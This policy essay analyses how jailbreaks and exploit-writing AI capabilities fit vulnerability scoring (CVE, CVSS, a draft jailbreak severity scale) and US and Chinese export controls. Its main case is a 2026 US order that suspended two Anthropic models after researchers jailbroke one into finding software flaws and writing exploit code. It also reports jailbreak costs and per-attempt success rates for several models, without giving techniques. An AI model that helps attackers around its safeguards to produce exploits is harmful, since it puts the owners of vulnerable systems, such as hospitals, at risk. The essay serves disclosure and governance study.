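OpenAI draws a similar line in its CVE policy. It calls jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage rules "AI model safety vulnerabilities", but excludes them from the policy and sends reporters to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, including bounties for those that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, has found that companies dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

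NVIDIA makes the most careful case for keeping models off the CVE list. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed. The flaw is in the application that let the query through, so the CVE number belongs to the application. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise only applying its training, and that the application around it should have caught the request. It allows a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the poisoned weights are a specific object that people can identify and track.

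NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a vulnerability number: has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it? An unusual ability to write exploits is specific to a model, as the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor showed. But the model hasn't failed at anything, and the hospital can't fix it.

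I think NVIDIA is right about the CVE list, because the list would become less useful if it mixed flaws that users can patch with abilities they can't. But its advice to put the defence in the application is limited when a developer publishes a model's weights. An attacker can then write an application without filters, and is unlikely to report their absence as a flaw.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it unlocks

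On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which the company was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It cited CVSS as an example of what an agreed standard could look like. Anthropic had a strong interest in such a scale because the US government had just restricted two of its models after a report of a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

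In a fuller draft that followed within days, Anthropic named the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
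- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

An assessor scores each criterion and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is expected soon, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

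The draft's examples use Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have rated as more severe than the same jailbreak today. It would now rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. A CVSS base score, by contrast, is supposed to stay constant over time. Analysts assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw, so how hard it is to find doesn't affect the score.

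The intruder's jailbreak, which scored zero under CVSS, could therefore score anywhere on the new scale. It would score near the top if it reliably produced exploits that other tools couldn't and anyone could find the jailbreak online, but at the bottom if a free model could write the same code.

To score capability gain, someone has to find out what the model can do and compare that with what else is available. Neither a CVE number nor a CVSS score requires this comparison. But the scoring starts only when somebody reports a jailbreak. A customer with permission to use the model for security work can get the same exploit without a jailbreak, so nobody scores it.

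OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software risks, is working on a broader scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes version 0.8, which covers manipulated models, poisoned data and misaligned agents, and starts with the risks of AI agents. Like CVSS, it comes with a calculator. The newsletter's author, a founding member of AIVSS, would like Anthropic's scale to merge with an independent effort like this one. The author has an obvious interest in that outcome, but companies shouldn't have the last word on how badly their own safeguards have failed.

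### What happened to CVSS scores

The Resilient Cyber newsletter bases its main warning on how organizations used CVSS scores. The scores were meant to describe severity, but for years US federal agencies and many companies also used them to decide what to repair first. Attackers may be widely exploiting a moderate flaw while a severe one is on a machine they can't reach. The newsletter cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

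One of the other tools built to fill the gaps, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, using data from several security companies. A similar tool for jailbreaks would be hard to build. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it holds most of the evidence of who is using a jailbreak and for what, so outsiders would have to rely on what the company chose to share.

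Resilient Cyber also argues that a jailbreak score should reflect where the model is running, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. This is right when the danger is to the organization running the model. Where the model runs matters less for the intruder, who uses the code elsewhere and may need only a chatbot if the model behind it can write exploits.

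Anthropic's draft avoids part of the trouble with CVSS by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. But that comparison will need constant updating, and it makes one company's scores depend on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be beaten for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If a jailbroken rival counts as an available tool, then a cheap jailbreak of one model lowers the score of every jailbreak that unlocks the same capability in another.

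### Flaws that never quite close

A patch usually fixes a software flaw for users who install it. Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely. Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique in the June report, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Someone may still find a different wording that works. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

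In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof doesn't establish that anyone can find a successful prompt quickly, and the difficulty varies a great deal between models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at 1.4%, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts were independent. They may well not be, and a company that monitors its customers might close the account first.

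A company can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, and a severity scale helps it decide which to deal with first. But the CVE process relies on the assumption that a report leads to a repair and that users are safe once they have it. A company that has blocked a jailbreak can't promise that users are safe, because the next one may unlock the same capability.

### Models that report flaws

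The CVE system is starting to accommodate AI models in a different role, as finders of flaws. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then the CISA official responsible for the programme, said AI companies should be better represented in it. For a six-month trial period, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies give CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other people's software.

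A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence and, where feasible, a suggested fix. The company can't assign a number to a flaw in a product whose supplier is already a numbering authority. It must tell other suppliers that they can choose who assigns the number, and it may assign one itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

These conditions respond to strain on the reporting system. The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025, and one forecast put the 2026 total at 70,135. At a forum in July, maintainers of free software complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and long AI-written submissions that made real flaws harder to spot (CVE Program, 2026). Several speakers warned that a longer list of flaws does not necessarily mean greater danger, since attackers use only a small share of them.

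The pilot covers neither flaws in the models themselves nor their capabilities. If a model finds a thousand weaknesses in other people's software, the CVE list could gain a thousand records, but none would describe the model's ability to find more. Johannes Kaspar Clos, a disclosure expert at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the prospect of AI companies joining the programme, but told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should have disclosed what such models can do before putting them on the market. The CVE system has no type of record for that disclosure.

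## How would an export office classify an AI model?

Export control seems better suited to dangerous capabilities than a list of software flaws is. Governments created it to decide who may have things that work as their makers intended, such as machine tools that can also shape missile parts. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system for such "dual-use" goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its officials can refuse a licence without finding a defect in the product.

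But they do need an item they can describe on a list and a moment when it leaves the country. Model weights are a file, so officials can list them and forbid a company to send them abroad. The ability to write exploits is much harder to list or to control in this way. Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model wants to sell to customers abroad. It begins with export classification, which means deciding which entry of the control list, if any, covers the model. Companies can decide this themselves or ask the Bureau.

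### From jurisdiction to a list entry

The company first checks whether the model is subject to the regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations apply to all items in the United States, all items of US origin anywhere, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from controlled US ones. A US company's model weights on a US server are covered if they count as an item. The Bureau then has authority over them, but many items under its authority need no licence.

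Next the company decides whether the model is a commodity, software or technology. A commodity is a physical good, software is programs, and technology is information needed to develop, produce or use something else. The code that runs the model is software. The weights are harder to classify because they are numbers, not instructions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that the word has been there since at least 1996. The firm also points out that technology has to be needed for some other item. That item is hard to identify when some customers use the model for spreadsheets and others use it for exploits.

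The company then looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List. One entry, 4D004, covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver programs that break into computers. Like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model can write such programs but wasn't specially designed to. The company could conclude in good faith that no entry fits, and the model would then be "EAR99", the label for items subject to the regulations but not on the list. Most EAR99 items can go to most buyers without a licence.

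The Bureau can add entries quickly through a temporary series, 0Y521, for items it wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests using the series for AI models once the government has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Writing such an entry would be difficult, because one that set a maximum test score would also have to specify the model's version, its tools and the budget for the test.

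Finally, the company checks for exclusions, which the regulations treat as a matter of jurisdiction. The regulations don't cover technology and software that someone has published, which includes posting them on the internet for anyone to download and pass on. They also don't cover results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, unless a company later decides to keep those results to itself. The Bureau's authority over weights that a company keeps on its own servers therefore ends if the company releases them to everyone.

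Some encryption software remains subject to the regulations even after publication, and so do files for making guns or their frames if a user can feed them straight into a 3D printer or machine tool. The gun rule is an encouraging precedent because it controls a public file based on what people can make with it. The Bureau could try to write a similar rule for weights that let users produce exploits, but it would have to stop the developer before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

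### Sending an answer instead of a file

An item on the list needs a licence only if someone exports it. Sending it out of the United States is an export, and so is "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The regulations call this second kind a deemed export and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when the person learns it through speech or writing.

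Showing a foreign engineer a controlled program's source code in a California office can count as a "deemed export" and may require a licence. Letting the engineer use the finished program there doesn't require one, because deemed exports don't include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If model weights were controlled technology, letting the engineer examine the weights file could be a deemed export.

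When a customer abroad asks a model for an exploit through an API, the weights stay on a server in the United States and only the answer is sent abroad. Unless that answer counts as an item, no item has left the country. The customer can still do almost anything that a person with the weights could do, except retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

The Commerce Department classified cloud computing as a service long before companies sold language models. In 2008 a company asked whether the export regulations applied to renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that this was a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, so the provider didn't have to ask customers their nationality.

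In a second opinion, from 2011, the Bureau said that a cloud provider doesn't make a deemed export when its foreign administrators can access controlled data that customers have stored (Nixon Peabody, *The export control implications of cloud computing*, 2011). Lawyers often cite this opinion as permission for remote access, but it didn't address customers using software remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed a company's plan to let people abroad use programs on its servers without downloading them. The Bureau replied that "there is no export of software", so it had no basis for requiring a licence. This held even for foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs.

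Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view, since the remote user gets the same use out of the program as someone who has installed it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing for cloud companies, welcomed the three opinions as an effective safe harbour. Their literalism makes them useful to companies, which can easily tell whether they have sent someone a program. The difference between using a program and having it may not matter much to national security for ordinary software, but it matters more when the program can write many others on request.

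The opinions could be read more strictly. The Bureau added in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" when a server sends results back. If a model's answer contained controlled technology, such as unpublished instructions for making an item on the list, the answer might need a licence even though the weights stayed where they were. It isn't clear who would have to apply. In 2009 the Bureau reasoned that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of its users' results, and that a user abroad can't be the exporter either, because an exporter has to be in the United States. But that provider only rented out computers. A company that also supplies the model contributes much more to the answer, so the Bureau could treat it differently.

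Export rules also restrict knowingly helping with weapons, even if no item moves. The Bureau reminded cloud companies in 2009 that Americans need a licence for services that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. The regulations now also cover nuclear explosives and some work for foreign military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a company can't ignore obvious signs that a customer is working on weapons. But even if a test shows that a model could help with a biological weapon, the company still doesn't know which customer will ask it to. The restriction also doesn't cover helping an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's computers.

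Companies relied on the cloud opinions for more than a decade, until Commerce departed from them in its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models. Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would authorize the Bureau to regulate remote access to items subject to the regulations. The bill was still pending on 30 June 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

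Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this authority today. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims. If the bill passed, the Bureau would still have to decide which models need a licence. An exploit-writing model with no entry on the list would be EAR99 whether customers downloaded it or used it through an API.

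### The entry written for weights

The United States has written one list entry for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created entry 4E091. The E stands for technology, so the Bureau classified weights as technology, at least for this purpose. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them.

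The Bureau tried to prevent evasion. The entry covered weights made abroad if the developer had produced them with certain controlled chips or computers, and it also covered foreign-made weights that someone had since fine-tuned or compressed. Without the provision on modified weights, a company could have argued that a small amount of extra training had turned the weights into a different item. But the entry included no test of what a model could do, and it did not treat use through an API as an export.

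Commerce never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the provision on foreign-made weights was still there in August 2026.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips, formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept a few parts of the earlier rule, but not the entry for model weights, 4E091, which Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists among the provisions removed. The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights.

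### Remote access to chips

The same rule does restrict one kind of remote access. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the agency wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way.

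Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. A data centre that already serves such companies must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

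The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the size of the numbers the chips work with. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

The Bureau justifies the rule largely by what AI models could do. It warns that foreign companies could train or run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage. But the licence requirement depends on how much computing power a company can use and where it has its headquarters, and nobody has to test the models. This requirement is easier to enforce than a test of capability and may prevent some dangerous models from being trained, but it doesn't help an official decide whether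 a finished model is safe to send abroad.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for remote access without entirely overturning it. The Bureau left its earlier opinions in place and attached conditions to the export of the chips, which are physical goods it could already control.

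### What a compute threshold misses

Suppose Commerce brought back 4E091 tomorrow. The company with the exploit-writing model would have to work out whether it had used 10²⁶ operations in training. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In many large models, these are only a fraction of the total. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust its weights.

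If the model has 100 billion active parameters and the company trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18% of the threshold. The company could send the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091, even if the model wrote better exploits than any other.

| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
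|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18% |
| A larger model with the same data | 560 billion | 30 trillion | about 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 101% |
| The same size of model with more data | 100 billion | 170 trillion | about 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 102% |
| Extra training on 1,000 examples | 100 billion | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | less than 0.00001% |

The last row assumes that each example is 10,000 tokens long. Tuning the model on that many answers from a stronger one raises the company's total by only about one three-millionth. A better scaffold or more time to answer adds nothing, because neither involves training. The company's customers could therefore get a much more capable system without any change in the company's position under 4E091.

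The threshold can also be too strict. A developer that spends 10²⁶ operations training a model would need a licence to export the weights even if the model were poor at writing exploits and of little use to a weapons maker. As training methods improve, developers can get more ability out of the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

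Officials still have good reasons to classify models by training compute, as some AI safety laws do. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and an inspector can check it against data centre records, both without testing the model. A compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but under 4E091 it would also have been the final test of which weights needed a licence.

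### China's three tests for large models

China is considering an entry that a technology could meet in more than one way. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI.

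The draft would cover a large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The company's model falls below the training threshold. It might meet the parameter threshold, since a model with 100 billion active parameters can have far more in total. It might also rank in the top ten if it is good enough overall.

The top-ten test is probably the closest of the three to a measure of capability, because people usually rank models by how well they perform. But a general ranking may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill, and a model can drop to eleventh place without becoming any less able to write exploits. Together, the tests would cover more models than a compute threshold alone, but none requires anyone to find out what a malicious user could do with a model.

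According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft has separate entries for AI-driven generation of malicious code and AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. These entries describe what the technology does, whatever the size of the model. They clearly fit a tool built for hacking, but it is less clear whether they would cover a general-purpose model with no separate hacking technology inside it. The company had the same difficulty with entry 4D004.

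Other entries in China's draft export controls protect Chinese secrets more than people abroad who might be harmed. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. It would also ban exports of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. An agent with no unusual abilities could fall under that ban because of whom it serves.

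The ministries have also chosen not to control most remote use. Yicai Global reports that access through an API, an app, a website or online software would fall outside the controls on large-model technology, as would small models that run on a user's own device. Installing a large model on a foreign customer's machines could require permission. A Chinese company that runs the model abroad on its own cloud could get easier treatment, perhaps because it keeps control of the weights.

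The draft had not been adopted when the comment period closed on 15 November 2026. But since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any technology the draft lists, naming the recipient, destination and intended use. This applies when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use there, or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. A foreign customer asking a hosted model for an exploit doesn't fit any of these cases.

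The draft's other large exclusion is for technology already in the public domain, which covers openly released models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than 2 trillion parameters, enough to meet the draft's second test, but it is excluded because Moonshot released the weights openly. The ministries may still want a say when a developer first releases a new model, although MOFCOM has said that exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. If Moonshot had kept the weights private and wanted to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, it might have needed permission under the draft.

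## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

Published export rules gave the US government little control over a model that stays on its developer's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used a private letter to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours no customer anywhere could use them. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

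### From launch to recall

Anthropic had released both products on Tuesday, 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

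The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving it to any "foreign person", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer against the government, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

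Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the shutdown would have been much smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. Anthropic would also have needed proof of immigration status, because a foreign citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a "foreign person" under the export rules. It would have had to collect this information for a product that it says had reached hundreds of millions of people.

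Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

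### A letter that works at once

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that other companies may be able to make without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send such a letter privately, without proposing a rule or inviting comments, and it takes effect immediately.

Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule. A chipmaker knows what it is selling and to whom, so it can comply by holding back a shipment. Anthropic had no shipment to hold back and could not identify the customers it was supposed to refuse.

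Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology away from the military intelligence agencies of certain countries. Neither ground depends on an entry in the control list, so Lutnick could cite them even though the government had already promised not to enforce the only entry written for model weights.

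### What did foreign users receive?

Both grounds cover exports of technology or some other item, so Commerce had to be able to identify what Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous content of some answers, and access to the running model.

| Possible item | Does a customer abroad receive it? | Main difficulty for the order |
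|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | A control would reach foreign employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary customers |
| Information in the model's answers | Yes | Lutnick named no controlled product that the answers would help anyone make or use |
| Use of the running model | Yes | The Bureau had advised in 2014 that remote use of a program is not an export of software |

According to Mayer Brown, if the model itself was the controlled item, Commerce was treating a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving someone access could then count as "releasing" that technology. The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Fable 5's customers saw its answers but not its weights, architecture or source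 code.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers gradually give the technology away. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can sometimes work back from them to the source code. That is a fair reading of the present rule, but the comparison understates the risk, because reconstructing source code is slow and distillation can work with surprisingly few answers. Congress may have good reason to change the rule, but that doesn't mean Commerce can already read it differently.

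The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. This argument looks weaker, because customers could use Fable 5 but not download it or pass it on.

The theory about answers is the most promising for the government because the answers do cross the border. Rozenshtein suggests that help with controlled hacking tools could count as technology under the regulations. But this theory would justify controlling only answers of that kind. To ban all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters let through so many of these answers that no narrower control would work.

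### The two grounds, read closely

The emerging-technology law does allow control by letter. Its text, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets Commerce impose temporary controls, for example by telling a company that it needs a licence. But the power applies to technology that federal agencies have already jointly identified. When identifying it, the agencies must consider what other countries are developing and whether controls would slow the technology's spread, and give the public a chance to comment. It is not clear that they ever did this for models like Fable 5.

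The same law also tells Commerce to consider where the technology is being sent and who will use it when choosing how strict a control should be, but Lutnick applied the same requirement to Canada and China. The law forbids Commerce to use this power on anything covered by an older exemption in sanctions law for books, films and other "informational materials". The Harvard essay says that export regulations lack this exemption, but the emerging-technology law incorporates it by reference. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational material is an open question.

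Under the second ground, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". The regulation lists agencies in ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It defines an end use narrowly, as work on certain military items that support such an agency. A spy's use of Fable 5 to break into a hospital might not meet that definition, but the spy's agency could still be an end user, so the end-user part of the regulation fits the government's worry better.

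A rule about ten countries can also cover exports to other countries, because the agencies it targets count as end users wherever they are. A customer in Canada, for example, could be acting for one of them. Officials could reasonably worry about this with Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. It is harder to see why they included Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners had. A ban on every foreigner in the world also requires a very broad reading of the word "specific". Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

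Applying for a licence would probably not have helped. The Bureau reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, and applicants must report everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. A company trying to serve spreadsheet users in Toronto would have nothing to report and no obvious way to overcome the presumption.

### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick cited the risk of diversion but did not say what prompted the order. Other officials and Anthropic gave their own accounts. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted US officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak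 gave users an operable cyber weapon. Rozenshtein relays Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic may have had only hours to respond. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted it on Friday, the day of the order. That evening, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the government's letter gave no details.

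Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so controls on Fable 5 could not have kept this particular ability out of China.

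These results are strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have produced. Anthropic sets its filters to block many harmless requests so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through, and says the jailbreak only unlocked requests within this safety margin. But officials knew that Anthropic had described the model behind the filters as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they might reasonably have asked whether someone could extend the technique to harder tasks. Anthropic answered that no tester had yet found a jailbreak that opened a wide range of cyber capabilities.

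Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the finding, and its first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. That code seems to have mattered, since Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that the White House appeared alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", meaning code that demonstrates a vulnerability.

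Outside experts mostly supported the company. Resilient Cyber cites Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has discussed reviewing parts of Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it." It is unclear how many of them had seen the report.

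### The repair

Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says the Center also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim that.

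When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities, so the fix may have changed little about what a customer could do. But it restored a barrier in front of the stronger model, which was useful if someone might have widened the original gap. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

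### The case for acting first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer named Loveless defends the order, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods, and that they exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as a model that helps both defenders and attackers. Loveless says that if officials believe a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, they should stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

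This is a serious argument because officials can restore access to a model after two weeks, but they can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already copied. They also couldn't have checked Anthropic's claims thoroughly in an afternoon. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so a report of a smaller jailbreak was a reason to look harder.

The argument is stronger for a short emergency pause than for what Lutnick ordered. He set no end date and gave Anthropic no list of things to fix. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed for the repair. Lutnick exempted them only in the second letter, and only for Mythos 5. Security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers could still use the other models that Anthropic had tested.

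### Was it political?

There was reason to suspect that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had designated it a supply-chain risk. That separate dispute was still in court in November 2026, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that all this made it hard to tell whether officials were acting out of concern for safety or trying to crush a company they disliked.

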